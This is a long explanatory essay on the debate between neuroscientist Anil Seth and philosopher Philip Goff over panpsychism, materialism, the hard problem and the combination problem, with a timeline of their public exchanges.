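# Anil Seth and Philip Goff on panpsychism

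## What do Seth and Goff believe, and where have they argued?

Anil Seth and Philip Goff disagree about panpsychism, the view that consciousness is fundamental and exists throughout the physical world, in very simple forms at the lowest level. Seth, a neuroscientist, thinks panpsychism explains nothing and nobody can test it. Goff, a philosopher, replies that materialism, the view that consciousness is wholly physical, is no easier to test and cannot account for what experience is like.

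Seth is Professor of Cognitive and Computational Neuroscience at the University of Sussex and directs its Centre for Consciousness Science, according to the Humanists UK lecture page *What is consciousness?* (2025). Goff is a professor of philosophy at Durham University. His book *Galileo's Error* (2019) made the case for panpsychism to general readers, and much of the later argument concerns it. The two are friends, and they agree on more of the neuroscience than the dispute might suggest.

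"Consciousness" here means having experiences of any kind, even without thought, language or a sense of self. A mouse in pain is conscious in this sense. When Goff attributes consciousness to an electron, he means an experience far simpler than the mouse's pain.

### The hard problem

In the mid-1990s the philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the question of how and why physical processes give rise to experience. If neuroscientists could trace every step from light striking the eye to a person saying "red", they would have explained how the brain tells colours apart and reports on them, but someone could still ask why seeing red feels like anything.

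Materialists, dualists and panpsychists interpret the same brain data differently. In an example from Goff (2019), *A Post-Galilean Paradigm*, neuroscientists find that feeling hungry goes with a certain kind of activity in the hypothalamus. A materialist holds that the activity constitutes the hunger, so a good enough physical account would explain it. A dualist holds that the hunger is non-physical and that the brain activity brings it about through extra laws of nature linking the two. A panpsychist of Goff's sort holds that the hunger is what the brain activity is in itself. Goff (2018), *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism*, a blog post, laid out these three readings and argued that a neuroscientist who finds correlations need not choose between them.

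Goff and Moran write in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* that panpsychists agree with dualists that nobody can explain consciousness in more basic terms, and with materialists that it belongs to the material world.

### Seth's real problem

Seth thinks the hard problem is a bad place to start. He instead proposes what he half-jokingly calls the "real problem" of explaining, predicting and controlling the particular properties of experience in terms of processes in the brain and body.

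One of his examples is the difference between ordinary wakefulness and general anaesthesia. The brain is the same in both cases, but under anaesthesia the experience is gone or nearly gone. A researcher working on the real problem asks what changed in the brain's activity, then uses the answer to predict whether a given patient is aware. Another example is the experience of owning a body. Quanta Magazine's *Anil Seth Finds Consciousness in Life's Push Against Entropy* (2021) describes a set-up in Seth's laboratory in which a volunteer wears a virtual reality headset showing the chest of a mannequin. This can trick the brain into "feeling" touches that are not on the volunteer's body. An experimenter can therefore shift a person's sense of where their body is, even though that sense seems private and basic.

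Seth also told Quanta Magazine that all conscious experience arises from the brain's predictive models, which began with the need to stay alive. The brain has to regulate things like temperature to keep the body alive, and it does this better if it can predict how they will behave.

None of this answers Chalmers's question directly, and Seth doesn't claim it does. He expects the question to fade. He points out that heat turned out to be one thing, the average energy of moving molecules. Biologists instead explained life one property at a time, including metabolism and reproduction, and people stopped feeling that there had to be a vital spark as well. Seth thinks consciousness will probably be explained in the same way as life.

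Goff objects to how Seth divides up the subject. In Goff (2021), *Putting Consciousness First*, he rejected the idea that the hard problem concerns only why consciousness exists, as though materialists already had good explanations of what particular experiences are like. He thinks there are two hard problems. One is to explain why experiences are *for* someone, and the other is to explain why they have qualities, such as the smell of coffee or the deep red of a sunset. He considers the second more pressing. If he is right, scientists can't set the hard problem aside and work on what Seth calls the "real problem", because every particular experience raises the hard problem again.

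### How Goff arrives at panpsychism

Goff begins with Galileo. Before the scientific revolution, he says, people thought colours were on the surfaces of things and smells were in the air. Galileo wanted a science written in mathematics, which can express size, shape, location and motion but not the spiciness of paprika. He therefore moved the qualities out of the physical world and into the soul, where scientists would not have to deal with them. Goff concludes that physical science has done so well partly because its founders left experience out, so its success is no reason to expect it to explain experience.

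The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who is sympathetic to panpsychism, disputed this history and accused Goff of reading his own ideas about the mind back into Galileo. Goff cited historians of science in his defence, but he also said that his argument would survive if he were wrong about Galileo, since physical scientists have ignored these qualities ever since. That seems right, because the argument depends on a claim about the scope of physics, which Galileo mostly serves to illustrate.

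Goff then turns to what physicists do describe. An electron, for example, has mass and negative charge. Things with mass attract other things with mass and resist acceleration. Things with negative charge attract positive charges and repel negative ones. Goff calls such properties functional, meaning that they consist in how a thing or its parts behave. He contrasts them with a thing's intrinsic nature, which is what it is in itself, beyond what it does. He compares this to chess, where someone could know that a king moves one square in any direction without knowing whether the piece is wood or plastic.

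Several of Goff's readers objected to this step. One argued online that physicists do say what things are: gravity *is* the curvature of spacetime, and mass *is* interaction with the Higgs field. Goff replied that physicists characterise the Higgs field, too, by its effects on particles, so the same question arises about the field. But this shows at most that physicists describe only behaviour, not that there is anything more to find. Someone who thinks the world consists only of behaviour will see no gap. Goff also argues against that view. If physicists define each property by its effects on other properties, and define those by their effects in turn, the definitions either go round in a circle or never end. Another reader asked why the same demand doesn't apply to intrinsic natures, which would then need intrinsic natures of their own. In the journal issue on Goff's book, the philosopher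 Alyssa Ney also argued that these claims about physics and matter do too little to motivate panpsychism. Much of Goff's case depends on this step, though Seth has mostly criticised other points.

For the third step, Goff draws on the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington, both writing in the 1920s. As Goff tells it, they saw that two separate puzzles might have one solution. The scientific picture of the world had no place for consciousness, and it left out the intrinsic nature of matter. They suggested that consciousness is that intrinsic nature. On this view, a neuroscientist describes a brain process from the outside, by what it does, and the experience is that same process as it is in itself.

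Goff wrote in 2018 that mass *is* a form of consciousness, which physicists identify by its effects. This is a stronger claim than that a particle has a feeling in addition to its physical properties. In 2021 he corrected the physicist Sean Carroll, who had described panpsychists as comparing consciousness to electric charge. On Goff's view, charge is itself a form of consciousness. Carroll had also pointed out that a particle's charge never changes, whereas experience changes all the time. Goff saw nothing incoherent in a very simple mind whose one experience never changes.

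Goff also uses the identity claim to answer Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin who joined the argument in 2018. Mitchell argued that if a thing's intrinsic nature affects how it behaves, scientists can study it, and if it doesn't, it makes no difference to anything and nobody could ever know about it. Goff replied that there is only one set of properties, so consciousness does affect behaviour, and physicists have been describing its effects without knowing it. This answers the charge that consciousness would have no effects, but it also means that a panpsychist and a materialist can expect the same readings from every instrument, which is the basis of Seth's complaint about testing.

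Goff extends the argument from brains to electrons by appealing to simplicity in *Are electrons conscious?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog. He argues that brains are the only matter whose intrinsic nature anyone knows, and that people know it by having experiences. The simplest guess, he says, is that the rest of matter is of the same general kind.

Mitchell parodied this by arguing that everything is alive. Goff replied that life is a functional property, defined by growing, reproducing and so on, and that his own argument would fail in the same way if consciousness were functional too. He then conceded that the simplicity argument has force only for someone who already has good reason to reject materialism. His case for panpsychism therefore depends almost entirely on his case against materialism, which rests on the claim that nobody can capture the qualities of experience in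 the quantitative language of physical science.

### Do spoons have minds?

The dispute began with a news article whose headline mentioned conscious spoons and stones, and Seth joked about the spoons. Even sympathetic descriptions can be imprecise about which things panpsychists consider conscious. For example, the blurb for the Mindscape podcast interview *Philip Goff on Consciousness Everywhere* places consciousness "in atoms and rocks".

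Panpsychists of Goff's kind hold that the basic constituents of matter are conscious. This doesn't mean that every object made of them has its own mind, just as a crowd of people with minds need not have a mind itself. Panpsychists need a further principle to say which larger things are conscious, and Goff finds one from integrated information theory promising. The theory, proposed by Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its causal structure integrates information. In Goff's summary, a system becomes conscious when it contains more integrated information than its parts do. A spoon would have to meet this condition as a whole to be conscious, even if its particles had simple experiences. Goff accepts that panpsychists must also solve a separate difficulty, the combination problem, which is to explain how small minds could ever combine into a large one.

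### The exchanges so far

Seth and Goff's first exchange lasted five days, and their second was a set of journal articles. Since then, they have mostly debated in public conversations.

- **1–5 February 2018.** The journalist Olivia Goldhill had reported in Quartz that panpsychism was gaining academic credibility. Seth answered on his blog on 1 February, calling it a fringe view that consciousness science was getting on fine without. Goff replied the next day with Goff (2018), *Neuro-Fundamentalism and the Importance of Philosophy*, in which he accused Seth and Mitchell of dismissing philosophers' arguments without engaging with them. That weekend he woke with a bad feeling in his stomach, which he first took for indigestion and then diagnosed as guilt. His second and calmer reply followed on 5 February.
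- **2021.** The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* carried an issue of essays on *Galileo's Error*. Seth contributed an article at the last minute, defending materialism and the real problem, and Goff answered him in his replies to critics.
- **13 October 2021.** This is the date on Metacast's *Mind Chat* page for an episode of nearly two hours about Seth's book *Being You*. Goff hosts the podcast with Keith Frankish, a philosopher who denies that consciousness exists in the sense Goff has in mind, so Seth faced critics from opposite sides.
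- **20 May 2022.** The Panpsycast Philosophy Podcast (2022) staged a debate at the Tung Auditorium in Liverpool before an audience of more than three hundred. Seth and Goff shared the panel with Rowan Williams, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, and the philosopher Laura Gow.
- **November 2022.** Both men spoke in London at the annual debate announced in Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Can Consciousness Be Explained?* (2022), with the philosophers Louise Antony and Maja Spener. PhilEvents' *The Royal Institute of Philosophy Annual Debate* places it in a festival that ran from 10 to 19 November.
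- **15 October 2024.** Goff, in *Complete Archive*, his own list of appearances, gives this date for a discussion with Seth and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke.
- **By 1 May 2026.** Goff posted a video conversation with Seth on whether AI is conscious. Its description, which survives in a repost, Lifeboat Foundation's *Is AI Conscious?*, advertises a coming event that Durham University's *The Story of Everything* page dates to 1 May 2026.

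In that description, Goff writes that he thinks the AI conversation was their fourth public interaction and the first with just the two of them. The second claim fits the record, but the conversation appears to have been their fifth, since four recorded or public events came before it. Goff may not have been counting the episode of his own podcast.

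## Can neuroscience explain experience without panpsychism?

Goff's case for panpsychism only works if materialism is false. He acknowledged this in February 2018, prompted by Kevin Mitchell's parody about life. He answered the parody by saying that life consists in behaviour but consciousness doesn't. A standard materialist thinks consciousness also consists in behaviour, if "behaviour" includes what the parts of the brain do. If the materialist is right, consciousness isn't the intrinsic nature of the brain, and Goff has no reason to attribute it to electrons.

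In *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism*, Goff wrote that he had learnt something from Mitchell. He thought his academic book had made clear that his argument from simplicity depends on first rejecting materialism, but that his writing for general readers had not. He denied that this made his reasoning circular, because he uses simplicity only to choose among the views that remain once materialism is rejected, such as dualism. In a 2017 post for Oxford University Press, he had also declined to use the philosopher Galen Strawson's well-known argument for panpsychism, which holds that experience could never emerge from wholly non-experiential matter and so must have been there all along. One difficulty, Goff wrote, is that this argument leaves the combination problem unsolved.

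So if neuroscientists can explain experience in physical terms, Goff's panpsychism loses most of its support.

### Why Seth thinks they might

In his February 2018 blog post, Seth criticised the conceivability arguments often used to support the hard problem. A philosopher imagines a "zombie", an exact physical copy of a person with no experience, and concludes that the physical facts don't settle whether anyone is conscious. Seth replied that people can often imagine things only because they don't know enough. Someone ignorant of aerodynamics can picture a Boeing 787 flying backwards, but this gets harder as they learn more about wings.

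This is a good reason to distrust the zombie argument, though it doesn't refute it. An engineer can explain why a 787 can't fly backwards, but nobody can yet explain why a zombie couldn't exist.

Seth also argued that the mystery of consciousness may fade as the mystery of life did. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect and discussed its limits in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Anil Seth on the predictive brain and how to study consciousness*. One limit is that experience is private, so data about it are harder to get and less reliable. Seth doesn't think this defeats the analogy. He is more worried that life is "essentially a kind of functional thing" and that consciousness, at least on the surface, doesn't seem to be. He answers that life also looked like a different kind of thing, given the concepts people had at the time. He accepts that this answer can amount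 to "kicking the can down the road".

Seth's main positive idea is predictive processing, in which the brain starts with a guess about what is causing its sensory signals, compares the signals it expects with those it receives, and changes the guess to reduce the error. In his example, he carries a sheet of white paper from yellowish indoor light into daylight. The light reaching his eyes changes a lot, but the paper still looks white because his brain has allowed for the lighting. Seth goes further and proposes that what people experience is the brain's prediction, and that the incoming signals only correct it. He calls this "still really a hypothesis".

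In 2018 Seth suggested that scientists might explain what peripheral vision is like in terms of the brain's predictions about how uncertain its visual signals will be. He gave the example in one sentence, which might be expanded as follows. The eye picks up fine detail only near the centre of gaze. The brain expects signals from further out to be less precise, so it predicts only that something of roughly some size is there. If experience consists of such predictions, the edge of the visual field should seem vague without looking blurred the way a photograph can. Researchers could test this by changing how much uncertainty the brain expects while keeping the light on the eye the same, which should change how the edge of vision looks.

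Seth told Rodriguez that the same approach could explain why emotions feel so different from visual experiences. People see a cup as having a shape and a location, but they don't experience their spleen that way. The brain needs to track whether the body is staying within the limits that keep it alive, not what shape the spleen is. Its predictions about the body therefore concern how well or badly that is going, which would be why emotions feel good or bad. Seth concedes that precise experiments inside the body are hard to do. Still, an account like this would explain why one kind of brain process goes with one kind of experience and not another, rather than only showing that the two are correlated.

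Seth also complained in 2018 that critics ask more of consciousness science than of other sciences, where researchers are content if they can connect a mechanism to a phenomenon in detail and their predictions hold up. He said critics also want explanations of consciousness to feel satisfying. Crediting the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, Seth suggested that even a correct theory might never feel right, because the people judging it have the experiences it is about. He continued this defence in *The Real Problem(s) with Panpsychism* (2021), his article in the journal issue on Goff's book, arguing that materialist accounts have more explanatory resources than panpsychists tend to assume.

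### The blind neuroscientist

Goff answered that he doesn't rely on what anyone can imagine. He relies on what scientists can say in a purely quantitative language. With the version he gave in 2018 and the shorter one he addressed to Seth in *Putting Consciousness First* put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A neuroscientist blind from birth could read all of neuroscience in braille and still not know what it is like to see colours.
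2. If anyone could express the qualities of colour experience in the language of neuroscience, she would learn them by reading. So nobody can.
3. To explain those qualities reductively, a scientist would have to describe them and then derive them from processes in the brain.
4. So nobody can reductively explain them in the language of neuroscience.
5. The qualities of experience are either fundamental or deducible from more fundamental facts. If materialism is true, they are deducible from physical facts.
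6. They aren't deducible from physical facts, so materialism is false.

Goff says that people get information by attending to their experience, and that the blind neuroscientist lacks that information. An obvious response is that reading about an experience doesn't give anyone the experience, just as reading about digestion doesn't digest anything, but Goff says he means more than this. He accepts that she could learn a great deal about the structure of colour experience, such as where red lies in relation to other colours in hue, lightness and saturation, but thinks she would miss the redness.

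Goff has stated the conclusion with varying confidence. In 2018 he wrote that he could neither prove that neuroscientists would never bridge the gap nor rule out materialism with complete certainty. In 2021 he presented a short deductive argument and said Seth had given no reason to doubt either premise. In *Science vs. Scientism in Consciousness Research* (2023), he referred readers to his academic book *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality* (2017) for the most detailed version.

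### Goff's replies to Seth

Goff gave Seth the same answer about life as Mitchell, that life is a functional property and experience is not. Seth came to see this as the more serious difficulty for his analogy. Goff added in 2021 that all the data about life are public, whereas people know about their experiences through immediate awareness.

Goff also rejects the appeal to science's track record, arguing that Galileo left the qualities out of science. In an interview, *On the Mind-Body Problem* (Goff and Sobrado, 2026), he compared the appeal to saying that telescopes are so good for looking at stars that they would probably help in pure mathematics. His argument weakens one reason for believing materialism, but it isn't independent evidence against materialism. If experiences turn out to be complicated things that brains do, the track record is relevant.

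Goff's sharpest reply is about predictive processing. He thinks Seth starts by talking about what an experience is like, then shifts without saying so to its functional content, meaning what the brain represents and what it does with the representation. As a result, Goff thinks, Seth appears to have explained the quality of the experience when he has explained only its content. Goff calls this a "bait-and-switch" and credits Chalmers with exposing it in 1995. He made clear that he wasn't accusing Seth of doing it on purpose.

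Words like "aware" make it easy to move from a claim about what a system does to a claim about what it experiences. A system can be called aware of its internal states because it responds to them, and an engineer can build a system that does this. But "aware" can also mean that the system experiences those states.

The charge that Seth changes the subject only partly fits his examples. An account of expected uncertainty could explain why the edge of the visual field seems vague, and that vagueness is surely part of what peripheral vision is like. But the account would apply equally well to a camera system that tracked its own uncertainty, and it leaves open whether that system would experience anything. Emotion raises a similar problem. Seth can explain why the brain would track whether things are going badly for the body, but Goff would ask why tracking this feels bad.

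A blogger who admired Seth's book *Being You* made a related complaint in *Anil Seth’s theory of consciousness*. Seth is suspicious of functionalism, the view that mental states consist in what they do, yet most of his explanations looked functionalist to the reviewer. The reviewer, a functionalist, didn't mind this, but it is a problem for Seth because he can't answer Goff by saying that function is all there is.

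### From "cannot convey" to "cannot explain"

The weakest part of Goff's argument is the move from what scientists can't convey to what they can't explain. He defended this move in his 2021 reply to the physicist Carlo Rovelli, arguing that a theory that explains redness must first state what redness is, then account for it in more basic terms. But identifying an experience is different from conveying what it is like. A blind neuroscientist can identify the experience of redness, for instance as the one most people have when they look at a ripe tomato, and it isn't obvious that explaining the experience also requires conveying what it is like.

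Materialists have developed this thought into the phenomenal concept strategy, which Goff said in 2018 his full argument has to answer. On this view, people can think about one physical fact in two ways. A neuroscientist can think of a brain state by its place in a theory. Someone who is in that state can also attend to it and think "*this* feeling", using a concept that only people who have had the experience can have. The blind neuroscientist lacks the second concept, so there is a thought she can't think, but it doesn't follow that her books leave out a fact about the world.

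An analogy is a tourist who has a perfect map of Liverpool but doesn't know where she is. When she works out "I am *here*", she learns something she couldn't learn from the map, but she hasn't found a street missing from it.

Goff gives his reason for resisting this most clearly in the 2026 interview, where he told Sobrado, "I know what a pain essentially is when I feel it." If he is right, thinking about pain by feeling it is unlike pointing to a spot on a map, because the feeling reveals what pain is, and people can tell that it is more than behaviour. The argument therefore also needs the premise that having an experience tells people enough about its nature to rule out that it is a purely physical process.

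That premise is much less secure than the claim that experiences have qualities, which Seth accepts. Goff grants that introspection goes wrong in many ways, but he considers the basic knowledge that we have experiences with qualities more certain than any empirical fact. Someone could agree with this and still doubt that a person in pain can tell, from the pain, whether it is a pattern of neurons firing. On Goff's own view, pain is the intrinsic nature of some brain process, and nobody learns that by feeling pain. He could reply that we learn what pain is in itself by feeling it, and miss only what it does. But he would then be assuming the division between intrinsic nature and behaviour that materialists dispute.

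The materialist strategy has a drawback too. Mitchell, commenting on Goff's 2018 post, agreed that words can't convey the quality of an experience but didn't think much followed from this. He proposed that brain states entail experiences even though nobody can reduce their qualities to measurements of the brain. Goff asked what explains the entailment, and said that without an answer the materialist is left with a brute fact.

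Some materialists reply that an identity needs no further explanation, just as no one who knows that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens asks why they were the same man. This reply may save materialism, but it gives up on the kind of explanation Goff asks for. It is also hard to reconcile with Seth's hope that the mystery will fade. If people have two unconnected ways of thinking about one thing, the link between them might still seem arbitrary however much neuroscientists learn. That fits better with Seth's other suggestion, that a correct theory might never feel right.

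Goff's argument is a variant of the "knowledge argument" that the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something new, so Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. He later rejected this conclusion and came to think that to see red is to represent something as being red, and that the experience contains no extra redness beyond this. On this view, Mary is in a new state when she leaves the room, but she hasn't discovered a fact missing from the physical account.

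Jackson's change of mind shows that someone can find the example compelling and still come to distrust it, but it doesn't refute the argument, and Goff could say that Jackson was right the first time. In the interview, Sobrado raised both Jackson's retreat and illusionism, the view that consciousness as people ordinarily think of it is an illusion. Goff answered that he had never seen a good argument for illusionism. In 2021 he had written that he saw no stable middle ground between Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, who held that science need only explain what people can publicly observe. The phenomenal concept strategy is an attempt at such a middle ground, since it accepts that people know their experiences from the inside but denies that this makes the experiences non-physical. The strength of Goff's case against materialism therefore depends on how well he can answer that strategy.

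### Has materialism failed?

Goff also argues that physicalism has failed to produce results, telling a workshop at Marist University in New York State in September 2023 that it had led "precisely nowhere" on consciousness. Seth, who wasn't there, told *Scientific American* for its article *Is Consciousness Part of the Fabric of the Universe?* that physicalism was "doing just fine" and that criticising it for having failed was "willful mischaracterization".

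Seth and Goff judge neuroscience by different results. Seth points to experiments and predictions that tie brain processes to particular experiences. Goff calls most of this correlation, and he sees little agreement on a general theory even of the correlations. In the 2026 interview he said that nobody has yet explained a single experience in terms of neurons firing. By contrast, he said, once you know that the water molecules in ice are locked in a lattice, you don't still wonder why ice is rigid. Seth doesn't claim to have an explanation like that. In *Consciousness science* (2025), Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth called the biophysical basis of consciousness "a substantial challenge" for this century's science. But the lack of an explanation so far is weak evidence that there can't be one, so Goff still needs the argument from the blind neuroscientist.

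Seth is less committed to materialism than his argument with Goff can suggest. He described himself to Rodriguez as a "pragmatic materialist" who finds the view useful for research and doesn't think experiments alone could prove or disprove it. When Goff tells him that his findings are compatible with panpsychism, Seth grants that they may be, but asks whether anyone starting from panpsychism would have made them. This defends materialism as a way of doing research and leaves open whether it is true. Seth's position is still a problem for Goff, because Goff's case requires materialism to be false, not just unproven.

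Goff relied on the same thought experiment in February 2026, when he debated the philosopher Walter Veit online. Veit (2026) recounts in *My Debate With Philip Goff* that Goff asked whether a neuroscientist blind from birth would ever know what it's like to see red. Veit answered that she could learn something about it from the science, just as people who study bats understand better than most of us what it's like to be a bat. Goff agreed that she could learn a lot about the structure of colour experience, but asked again whether she would know what it's like to see red.

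## Does panpsychism explain anything, and can it be tested?

Even if Goff is right that materialism is false, panpsychism still needs support of its own. Seth thinks it has none, because it doesn't explain consciousness or lead to testable predictions.

Seth began the argument with *Conscious spoons, really?* (2018), a post on his blog NeuroBanter. He wrote that the main problem with panpsychism is that it leads to no workable experiments, not that it sounds crazy. He found it odd to invoke Arthur Eddington in its support, since Eddington had confirmed general relativity, another crazy-sounding theory, by experiment. In his book *Being You* (2021), Seth also criticised panpsychism as an explanation, calling it "an easy get-out to the apparent mystery posed by the hard problem" in a passage quoted by Scientific American. The abstract of *The Real Problem(s) with Panpsychism* makes both criticisms,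 and Goff and Moran summarise the article as a rejection of panpsychism as "untestable and therefore unfruitful".

In another passage the magazine quotes from that article, Seth wrote that asserting consciousness is everywhere doesn't explain why an experience of blueness is the way it is, what consciousness might be for, or why people lose it in dreamless sleep, anaesthesia and coma.

If the particles in a patient's brain are conscious, they presumably stay conscious even when anaesthesia makes the patient unconscious. To explain why the patient loses consciousness, a panpsychist therefore has to look for changes in how the brain is working, just as Seth does. Goff is happy to leave that search to neuroscientists, but then panpsychism itself adds nothing to the explanation.

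### Finding a place for consciousness

Goff answered the charge about explanation in *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism*. He argued that people know they are conscious, so any theory of the world has to accommodate consciousness. He thinks materialism can't do this and that panpsychism is the simplest view that can. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch had suggested on Twitter that this was an inference to the best explanation, and Goff agreed. He conceded that panpsychists don't explain consciousness in terms of anything more fundamental, but called the demand that they should "a prejudice of materialism".

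Goff uses "simplest" to mean that panpsychists need fewer basic kinds of property. Dualists need physical properties such as charge, as well as experiences and laws connecting the two. Panpsychists like Goff hold that charge is itself a form of experience. Roelofs, also writing as a panpsychist, defends the same idea in *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?* (2021), arguing that panpsychists interpret the physicists' picture of the world without adding to it.

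Goff is surely right that explanation has to stop somewhere. Physicists don't derive electric charge from anything simpler, but they accept it as basic because it explains so much, from how atoms bond to why a balloon sticks to a jumper. If consciousness is basic in the same way, it should explain something too. The obvious candidate is human experience. Goff said in the same post that panpsychists may be able to account for human experience in terms of simpler forms of consciousness, which raises the combination problem.

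### The combination problem

The worry goes back to the psychologist William James. He imagined giving twelve men one word each from a twelve-word sentence. Each man can think hard about his own word, but nobody is thinking the whole sentence. In the same way, billions of particles with tiny experiences don't obviously add up to one person who sees, hears and feels tired all at once.

Goff told Scientific American that the combination problem is "the serious challenge" for panpsychists and takes up most of their energies. Even so, in *Putting Consciousness First*, he told Seth that panpsychists swap the hard problem for the combination problem, which "looks more tractable". In a later paper, *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* (2024), he argued that solving the hard problem requires getting from quantities described from the outside to qualities known from the inside.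 The combination problem starts and ends with experience, so the gap is arguably smaller. He added that the knowledge argument doesn't obviously carry over to panpsychism.

Attributing experience to the parts as well as the whole helps less than one might hope in explaining how the parts produce the whole's experience. In William James's example, twelve men each think one word of a sentence, but this doesn't produce a thirteenth thinker who thinks the whole sentence. Goff himself has made one of the most thorough cases against panpsychists on this point.

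In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), Goff used the zombie argument against panpsychists, who often use it against materialists. He described a "microexperiential zombie", a physical copy of a person in which every particle has experiences but the copy as a whole has none. In one version, each particle feels slight pain. If someone sticks a knife in the zombie, it screams and runs away, but it doesn't feel the knife.

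A panpsychist might object that Goff had given the particles the wrong experiences, so he tried the ones he thought would most help the panpsychist's case. He supposed that he was feeling cold and tired and smelling roast beef, then imagined a copy of himself in which one particle feels cold, another feels tired and another smells the beef. This doesn't seem to guarantee that anyone has all three experiences together.

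Goff explained the failure with a principle he called "No Summing of Subjects", that the existence of some subjects of experience never logically guarantees the existence of another. With ordinary objects, such as three bricks sitting one on top of another, anyone who accepts the arrangement has already accepted that there is a stack. But someone can accept that all the small subjects exist and still coherently deny that the large one exists.

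He then considered ways a panpsychist might avoid the problem, such as a special relation that bonds small experiences together, or extra laws of nature that produce a large mind when small ones combine in the right way. He replied each time that people who reject panpsychism can use the same device with fewer assumptions. If extra laws can produce a mind from conscious particles, they could also produce one from ordinary particles, so the particles' consciousness would add nothing to the explanation. Producing a mind from ordinary particles in this way is property dualism, the view that brains have non-physical properties which laws of nature tie to their physical ones.

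### Has Goff answered himself?

The 2024 paper cites this argument and treats it as half of a dilemma. Some panpsychists think that a person's experience is nothing over and above the experiences of more basic things, a view philosophers call weak emergence. They face the problem of microexperiential zombies. Others think that extra laws of nature are needed to produce a person's experience, which Goff calls strong emergence. They face the same problem as dualists. If physical causes at the lowest level already account for everything a brain does, the new experience has nothing left to cause.

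Goff's proposed solution is a view he calls "hybrid cosmopsychism". Cosmopsychists hold that the basic conscious thing is the universe as a whole, and particles are only local disturbances in its fields. In Goff's version, those fields are forms of the universe's experience, which needn't involve any intelligence or purpose. Under certain conditions, a law of nature creates a new subject, such as a person or a mouse. Subjects therefore emerge strongly, but their experiences don't, because the new subject takes over experiential properties that the universe already had and gives them back when it stops being conscious. Goff compares this to a witch who passes her headaches to a passer-by, who then has her own headaches rather than similar ones.

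A further law has to limit what the new subject receives, because the fields inside a skull contain far more detail than anyone experiences. Under this law, a person receives only the aspects that match the brain's large-scale information structures.

Goff starts with the universe rather than particles because a person who took over the experiences of particles would get a heap of "pinpricks" without the relations between them. Even if six of someone's experiences depended on brain states arranged in a circle, the person wouldn't experience a circle. He argues that the universe's experience already has the structure that a human mind needs.

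This answers the 2009 paper only in part. Goff still accepts that small experiences don't by themselves guarantee a large one, and he closes the gap with extra laws. In 2009 he rejected that move, treating the need for such laws as a reason to become a property dualist. The laws give him no advantage over the dualist, whose own laws close the gap just as well, but his view better explains how experience can be a cause. A dualist's laws add experience to a brain that would apparently have run without it. On the hybrid view the experiences were there all along, as the fields that physicists describe, and only their owner changes. A person's pain can therefore have effects without any change to physics. Goff didn't weigh this advantage in 2009, and it gives someone who has already given up on materialism a reason to prefer his new view.

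Still, Goff hasn't explained why any arrangement of matter should produce a new subject. He treats it as a basic law, which leaves him with a brute fact, as he had complained Kevin Mitchell was. He could fairly reply that everyone's basic laws are brute, and that a materialist can't add a law about consciousness and remain a materialist. But then the combination problem looks more tractable mainly because panpsychists allow themselves laws that materialists don't.

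Goff considers the objection that his theory is ad hoc because it posits a radical change in nature that nobody can observe. He replies that the change is unobservable only from the outside, and that a partial description of reality will naturally leave some facts out. If he is right, no ordinary experiment will reveal the change.

### Seeing red

Suppose neuroscientists found a pattern of brain activity that always occurred when people saw red and never occurred otherwise. A materialist would say the pattern constitutes the experience, a dualist would say the pattern causes it, and a panpsychist would say the experience is the pattern's intrinsic nature. All three expect some such pattern, so finding it wouldn't support any one view over the others.

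The experimenters might try interfering with the brain, which is how scientists usually get beyond a correlation. Suppose the volunteer stops seeing red when they suppress the pattern, and reports a red patch when they stimulate it while her eyes are shut. This would show that the pattern matters. But materialists think the experience is the pattern, dualists think it is an effect of the pattern, and panpsychists think it is the pattern's intrinsic nature, so all three would expect these results. Precise timing wouldn't help much either, because the experimenters can tell when the experience happens only from what the volunteer says or does, or from more brain activity.

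Goff concludes that experiments can only establish more correlations, and that philosophers have to work out why the correlations hold. When Seth says nobody can test panpsychism, Goff replies that nobody can test materialism either. Roelofs agrees that no foreseeable public observation will distinguish the two views, and has yet to see a good answer to Goff's point.

Roelofs allows one unusual exception. Each of us can observe that we are conscious, and Roelofs thinks panpsychism predicts this while materialism gives no reason to expect it. The claim about materialism depends on an explanatory gap that materialists dispute. The claim about panpsychism has a problem too, because the zombies in Goff's 2009 paper are made of conscious particles but aren't conscious themselves. To predict that people are conscious from the fact that matter is, a panpsychist would also need a solution to the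 combination problem.

Critics also object that nobody has ever observed consciousness outside a brain. In *Can Panpsychism be Tested and Does It Matter?* (2019), a post on his blog Conscience and Consciousness, Goff replied that nobody has observed it inside a brain either. Failing to observe something counts against a theory only if the theory predicts that we would observe it, and panpsychists don't expect to see feelings in rocks. This is a good answer to the objection, but brains and rocks still differ because a person can report seeing red and a rock can't report anything. Goff admitted that observation alone gives no reason to accept panpsychism. He added that it gives no reason to believe in consciousness either, since people know about consciousness from their own case.

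Goff's reply works against anyone who thinks neuroscientists have confirmed materialism, but it does little to undermine Seth's research. An experiment could show that Seth's suggestion about peripheral vision is false, and a panpsychist could run that experiment. Seth's hypotheses are about which brain processes go with which experiences. Materialism is a further claim about why they go together, and only that claim is as untestable as panpsychism.

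Seth can still argue that materialism is the more useful of two untestable views. He told Scientific American that it offers more "empirical grip" than its rivals, and Goff accepts that it dominates among researchers doing the experimental science. Goff and Moran describe a claimed exception, the experimental psychologist Jonathan Delafield-Butt, who argues that replacing materialist assumptions with panpsychist ones gave him a deeper understanding of autism. If he is right, "unfruitful" is too strong a word for panpsychism. But another psychologist could presumably test his ideas about autism without accepting panpsychism.

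### The tests Goff proposes

Goff does think some discoveries would bear on the question. One would be strong emergence that changes what the brain does, meaning that the brain as a whole has causal powers nobody could predict from its parts. He imagines a superintelligence that knows everything about the particles and fields in his brain and uses physics to predict what they will do next. If the brain has such powers, some of these predictions will be wrong.

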